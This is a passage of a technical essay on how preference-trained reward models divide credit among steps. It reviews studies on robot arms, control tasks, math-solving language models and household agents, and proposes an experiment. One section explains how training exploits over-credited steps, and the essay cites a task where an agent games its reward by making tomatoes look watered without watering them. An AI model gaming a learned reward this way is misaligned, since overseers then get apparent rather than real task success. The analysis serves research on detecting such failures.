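A developer can also train a network to score the whole episode at once instead of summing step values. Reward models for language already score whole responses this way, and Preference Transformer goes part of the way by weighting each step according to the rest of the clip. A network that reads the whole episode can learn that the key and the push should be judged together, or that judges care most about endings. It can therefore fit verdicts that no sum of separate step values could.

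One score for the whole episode doesn't include a value for each step. Suppose the network correctly gives 2 to the episode with the open door and 0 to the others. Removing the key from the successful episode lowers the score by 2, and so does removing the push, so crediting each step with the drop from removing it assigns 4 points in total to an episode worth 2. The Shapley value gives each step 1. With return decomposition, the credit depends on the policy. If the robot pushes 90% of the time after turning the key, the predicted score after the key is 1.8, so the key gets 1.8 and the push gets 0.2. If the robot pushes only 10% of the time, the key gets 0.2 and the push gets 1.8.

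All of these divisions start from the same correct score, so better verdicts or a better network wouldn't show which one is right. A policy doesn't need that answer, because it only has to choose between the actions available in its current situation. Once the robot has turned the key, pushing scores 0.2 and walking away scores −1.8 for the first policy. For the second policy, pushing scores 1.8 and walking away scores −0.2. Pushing is better by 2 in both cases.

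## Does misplaced credit harm the trained policy?

A policy loses nothing from misplaced credit as long as it still prefers the right action in each situation, as the robot at the locked door does. The theorems on totals give conditions under which it will, and the robot arms that Tien and colleagues trained show how badly a policy can perform when a learned reward ranks policies wrongly. Neither measures how much of a policy's loss in performance comes only from how credit is divided among steps. Measuring that requires an experiment that keeps the reward model fixed and changes only how the policy uses the model's step values.

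### One advantage function, two kinds of update

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, including opening a door and inserting a peg. The recorded behaviour for each task came in equal parts from four versions of one policy, saved at different points in its training, with skill ranging from poor to nearly perfect. A simulated judge compared segments of 64 steps, rating each action by its log-probability under the best of the four versions. The researchers then fitted an advantage function *A* to these comparisons, using the usual loss on the sums of *A* over each segment.

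They trained the new policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. The two kinds of update differ in the weight:

$$w_{\text{segment}}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t}A(s_t,a_t)\Bigr),\qquad w_{\text{step}}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{A(s_t,a_t)}{\lambda}\Bigr)$$

The segment weight applies to every action in the segment. A small *λ* concentrates the weight on the best-rated behaviour. In these tasks, the segment method used a *λ* at which about 10% of the segments effectively counted.

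Suppose a good and a poor segment pass through the same two situations. Each good action is truly worth 0.5 and each poor one −0.5. The learned advantages below have the right totals, 1 and −1, but divide them badly. With *λ* = 1, the weights are:

| Action | Learned advantage | Single-step weight | Segment weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good segment, first action | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Good segment, second action | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
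| Poor segment, first action | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Poor segment, second action | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

With single-step weights, the policy learns the poor action in the second situation. With segment weights, it learns the good action in both.

The table below shows the average success rates over the ten tasks. For the advantage function, Taranovic and colleagues tried both a simple network that rates each action separately and a transformer that takes the whole segment as input.

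| Verdicts | Segment updates, simple network | Segment updates, transformer | Single-step updates, simple network | Single-step updates, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 52% | 40% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 78% | 67% | 63% |

With 50 verdicts, the single-step policies did worse than a policy that simply imitated recorded behaviour, which succeeded 46% of the time.

In a further test, Taranovic and colleagues fitted the transformer once, to 500 verdicts on 64-step segments, and then trained policies, changing only the length of the segments used in the update. Success fell from 78.2% with 64-step segments to 75.8% with 32 steps, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The advantage function was the same each time, so the drop came from applying it to shorter segments than those the verdicts covered.

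They also varied the length of the segments that the judge compared, collecting more comparisons for shorter segments to keep the amount of training data roughly equal. The two kinds of update are identical when segments are one step long. As segments grew, performance with single-step updates fell sharply, with the largest drop by a length of about 16, and it stayed low for longer segments. Performance with segment updates was much steadier.

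To examine the credit itself, the trained policy's ranking of the actions within a segment was compared with the expert policy's. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation, was 0.22 with segment updates and 0.05 with single-step updates. Segment updates did better on nine of the ten tasks. Even 0.22 is a weak correlation, and it measures credit only indirectly because it describes the trained policy's choices, not the learned advantages.

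### How much of the gap is due to credit?

The data suited segment updates because all 64 steps of a segment came from one policy. The segment's total therefore mostly indicates which of the four policies produced it, and a segment update mostly imitates the best of them. Taranovic and colleagues consider this setup realistic because human operators also differ in skill. They expect single-step weights would probably do better if quality varied independently from one action to the next, and they acknowledge that a uniform weight fits a segment poorly when it mixes good and bad actions.

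The single-step update also leaves out future rewards, so even potential-based shaping could mislead it. Two other methods in the same test, implicit Q-learning on learned advantages and Preference Transformer, also rely on step values learned from segment verdicts, but they estimate future reward as well. With 500 verdicts, they succeeded 71% and 74% of the time. They differ from PAWS in other ways, but their results suggest that much of the 11- to 15-point gap comes from using each step's value without estimating future reward. A policy trained with such estimates may lose considerably less from the same misassigned credit.

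Most of the labels were simulated, but in a small trial, ten people each compared 50 pairs of segments on two of the tasks. The two PAWS versions opened the door in 86% and 82% of attempts, against 77% for Preference Transformer, the best of the other methods. They pressed the button in 56% and 57% of attempts, against 55% for Preference Transformer. This shows that PAWS works with human labels, but the trial didn't include the single-step version, so it doesn't test whether human labels produce the same gap between that version and the other two.

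### Learned step rewards against raw comparisons

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) found less harm from learned step rewards. In Yu's method, eight episodes start from the same situation. At every time step, a simulated judge compares each pair of episodes still running by their true return from that step onwards. An action's credit is its average result, so five wins and two losses give (5 − 2)/7, or 0.43. A second version uses a critic network to predict each result from the two situations alone, then subtracts that prediction, so an action gets no credit for starting from a better position.

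Neither version uses a reward model. As a baseline, Yu fitted step rewards to the same comparisons and trained a policy on those rewards with PPO. The scores below are averages over ten runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Comparisons only | Comparisons with critic | Learned step rewards | Comparisons the reward model explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 99% |
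| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 100% |
| LunarLander, a simulated moon landing | 262 | 258 | 205 | 70% |
| Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm | −128 | −86 | −208 | 80% |

The approaches were broadly comparable on the statistical tests Yu had specified in advance, and learned step rewards were significantly worse only on LunarLander. Scores on the other tasks varied so much between runs that the tests could have missed sizeable differences.

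The LunarLander result is weak evidence about dividing credit, because the reward model ranked nearly a third of the comparisons incorrectly. Totals that inaccurate would be expected to produce a poor policy however the credit was divided among steps. The HalfCheetah result is more informative. The reward model ranked 99% of those comparisons correctly, and policies trained on its step rewards scored at least as well as those trained on the comparisons directly. They still reached only about half the 4,488 that PPO scored with the true reward. Bad credit could explain part of that shortfall, but every method that learned from comparisons fell short by a similar factor or more, and all of them lacked information about how large the differences in return were.

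The two studies can both be right because they gave the reward model very different evidence and used it differently:

| | PAWS | *Ordinal Credit Assignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 50 or 500 | Up to about 7 million in a run of 2 million steps |
| What each one covers | A 64-step segment | Everything from one step to the end |
| When they were collected | Before training | Throughout training |
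| How the policy uses step values | One at a time, or summed over a segment | Together with an estimate of future reward |

The second row probably matters most. A comparison that starts at step 10 and one that starts at step 11 cover the same two episodes except for step 10 itself. Millions of such overlapping comparisons provide much more information about single steps than a verdict on one fixed segment does. Yu's reward model also kept receiving comparisons from the current policy, so new mistakes could show up in the data. PAWS tested step rewards with much less evidence for them than Yu had.

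Yu also tested giving every step in an episode the same credit, with five runs per method. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained this way by comparing whole episodes scored −39 after 2 million steps, while the policy trained by comparing what followed each step scored 1,094. On Hopper, the two scored about the same, at 1,627 and 1,594. Giving every step the same credit is therefore not a safe default for long episodes. Segments of 64 steps, as in PAWS, may work because they are short enough to limit the noise.

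Training a policy without a reward model has another drawback when outcomes are random. In Yu's example, an action earns 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise. Its average is −1.1, but it beats a safe action worth 0 in nine comparisons out of ten, so training on comparisons favours it.

### How training finds the over-credited steps

Training steers a policy toward actions with high learned rewards, so the policy finds a reward model's mistakes far more often than a random test does. Suppose 100 actions all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model's errors average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical action's learned reward is then about right, but the action with the highest learned reward will be overrated by about 1.25, and the policy learns to take that action. If it can do so 20 times in an episode, it collects about 25 points of learned reward and no true reward.

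This can take a long time to become visible. In a common simplified model of training, the odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with its advantage in learned reward:

$$\frac{p_x}{1-p_x}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{x\,\Delta\hat r}$$

Here *p*₀ is the action's starting probability, *p*ₓ is its probability after an amount *x* of training, and Δ*r̂* is how far its learned reward exceeds that of the alternatives. Suppose the policy starts by taking an over-credited action once in 1,000 times, and Δ*r̂* is 1. The action's probability rises to 2% at *x* = 3, 50% at *x* = 6.9 and 96% at *x* = 10. If the action appears in one recorded episode in 1,000, it affects only about 0.2% of the comparisons, so the error would barely change the results of a test on held-out verdicts.

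Yu observed a similar pattern with a learned action value, which scores an action by everything that follows it. When this model alone supplied the credit, policies improved fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse. The model's accuracy stayed at about 67% throughout, but it was measured on comparisons between situations, and the policy exploited errors in how the model rated actions within them. The final scores were 798 on HalfCheetah and 522 on Hopper, well below those from comparisons alone. A version that kept the observed comparisons as a correction didn't deteriorate.

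In their 2025 reward-repair experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues linked a failure to the step rewards themselves. In one task, an agent must water tomatoes, but the hand-written reward also increases when it visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. The reference policy, which supplies the other episode in each comparison, actually waters some of the tomatoes and neglects the rest.

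When a judge prefers the reference policy's episode to one spent at the sprinkler, the ordinary preference loss can fit that preference by raising the reward of every step in the preferred episode, including wasted ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the ordinary loss did give too much reward to the reference policy's poor actions. In all four of their environments (the sprinkler task, traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing), policies trained on the resulting rewards earned lower and less stable returns than policies trained with the researchers' own loss, which favours lowering rewards in the rejected episode.

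This is the most direct evidence here that misplaced step rewards harm a policy, since the episodes came from the same procedure and only the way of fitting the correction changed. The evidence is still limited because each method had only three runs, the verdicts were simulated, and they did not plot the size of the credit error against the drop in return. Even the better loss did not remove every error. When they trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

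A policy can perform poorly for reasons other than misplaced credit. On long kitchen tasks in *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026), methods that learned step rewards from preferences did worse than a method that trained its critic on completed subgoals, even though the reward models had extra data on successes and failures. Subgoals give a learner information that the preferences may not contain, so the gap could be due to missing information as much as to misplaced credit.

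### Where a single result lands in language models

Researchers have recently measured how often credit goes to the wrong part of an episode for language models and agents. These measurements cover methods that spread one final result over all the steps, such as GRPO, but not learned step rewards.

In *FORKGRPO*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a language model solving grade-school math problems. They stopped an answer at three intermediate points and had the model finish it eight times from each. They measured the value of the segment between two consecutive points by the change in average score. Early in training, between 8% and 38% of the segments in failed answers had raised the expected score, so giving every segment the same credit would have punished useful work. Between 1% and 5% of the segments in successful answers had lowered the expected score.

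Some of these contradictions are sampling noise. The sign of a segment's value estimated from eight continuations matched the sign estimated from 32 in 92% of cases, which somewhat overstates the agreement because the eight were among the 32. The 1% to 5% could therefore be mostly noise, but the upper part of the 8% to 38% range is too large to be mostly noise.

Correcting the credit made only a modest difference. Over five short training runs, accuracy was 88.8% with ordinary GRPO and 89.7% when the model also trained on continuations from intermediate points. Adding segment credit raised it by about another 0.6 percentage points, to 90.3%. As in the earlier example of the two greetings, wrong credit in single answers largely averages out over many new answers. This result doesn't apply to a learned step reward, which can repeat the same mistake every time the step occurs.

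In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based world, with up to 30 steps per episode. Their method, FAULT, has the agent review each finished episode, name its errors and quote the steps where they occurred. A program checks the quotes, and the training penalises those steps. The size of each penalty comes from a regression of success on the rates of different kinds of error, so it can be confounded in the same way as a player rating.

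Zhu and colleagues used a separate language model to check which steps were penalized most. In each of 300 failed episodes, the model marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. The researchers then ranked each episode's steps by penalty and scored the ranking 1 if the marked step came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on, allowing an error of one step.

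| Method | Average score for locating the judge's step | Largest penalty exactly on the judge's step |
|---|---|---|
| FAULT | 0.494 | 82 of 300 |
| GiGPO, which compares returns from shared situations | 0.303 | 21 of 300 |
| Random ranking | 0.266 | – |

GRPO was close to random, and GiGPO's largest penalty usually came several steps too late. But FAULT's largest penalty also missed the judge's exact step in nearly three quarters of the episodes. The judge's choice is itself uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues did not replay the episodes to confirm that correcting the marked step would have changed the result, and two language models can agree on a plausible but wrong explanation.

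Better credit placement was associated with better policies on long tasks. Starting from the same model, FAULT succeeded on 91.0% of unseen household tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO and 71.6% for GRPO. On question-answering tasks of at most four steps, where credit has less room to go wrong, FAULT did slightly worse than GiGPO and GRPO, at 43.8% against 46.5% and 45.7%. FAULT's advantage on long tasks isn't due to placement alone, because it also learns from groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, which give GRPO no signal. An earlier design that spread a diagnostic penalty over every step reached 77.6%, but it also differed in other ways.

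### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies measures both the error in learned step rewards and the resulting loss in policy performance while keeping everything else the same. A study could do this in a simulator, which should be small enough to calculate the true value of every action exactly, because training noise can hide the effect. In Yu's Hopper experiment, for instance, the average score was 1,881, with an uncertainty of about 400 points in either direction.

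The experimenters would choose two kinds of step and vary how often they occur together, from independently to always. For each setting, they would simulate verdicts from the true returns and fit a reward model. They would then measure

$$E=\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat A(s,a)-A(s,a))^2\bigr]},\qquad L=J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$$

*E* is the credit error. *Â* and *A* are one policy's advantages under the learned and the true rewards, averaged over the situations that the recorded and newly trained policies visit. *L* is the policy loss, the best policy's true average return minus that of the policy trained on the learned rewards.

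The experimenters should take one fitted reward model and move credit between the two steps. A correlation between *E* and *L* cannot isolate the effect of misplaced credit, because a badly fitted reward model also gets the totals wrong. If the two steps always occur together in the record, moving credit between them leaves every recorded return and every prediction on held-out verdicts the same. Any change in the trained policy must then come from the division of credit.

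A simple case shows what the results might look like. Suppose one step is worth 1 and its constant companion is worth nothing, as with the programming agent's tests and summary. A reward model wrongly gives a share *e* of the credit to the companion. After the verdicts are in, the useful step acquires a cost *c*. The policy now skips the useful step whenever *c* is greater than 1 − *e*, and loses the 1 − *c* it could have earned. If *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss is

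$$\int_{1-e}^{1}(1-c)\,dc=\frac{e^2}{2}$$

The best policy earns 0.5 on average, so misplacing a tenth of the credit loses 1% of the achievable return, misplacing half loses 25%, and misplacing all the credit loses all of it. Small errors would be nearly harmless in this case, but the loss could grow much faster in a long episode, where a policy can repeat an over-credited step.

The experimenters should use each reward model to train four policies: one that uses single-step values alone, as in the PAWS comparison, one that also estimates future reward, one that trains on whole segments, and one that trains on undivided episodes. They should also vary how long training lasts and whether new verdicts are added during it. A final round with human judges would show whether the results hold when verdicts aren't sums of step values.

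People who think only totals matter would expect *L* to stay low for the policies that look ahead, at least when one recorded policy covers the new behaviour. Those who add assumptions would expect *L* to fall when the assumption matches the true credit and to rise when it doesn't. The sceptics would expect *L* to rise as the steps become harder to separate, whichever assumption is used, and to fall again only with labels on individual steps or with undivided credit. The runs that best distinguish these predictions are those in which the two steps always occur together in the record but the new policy can take one without the other.
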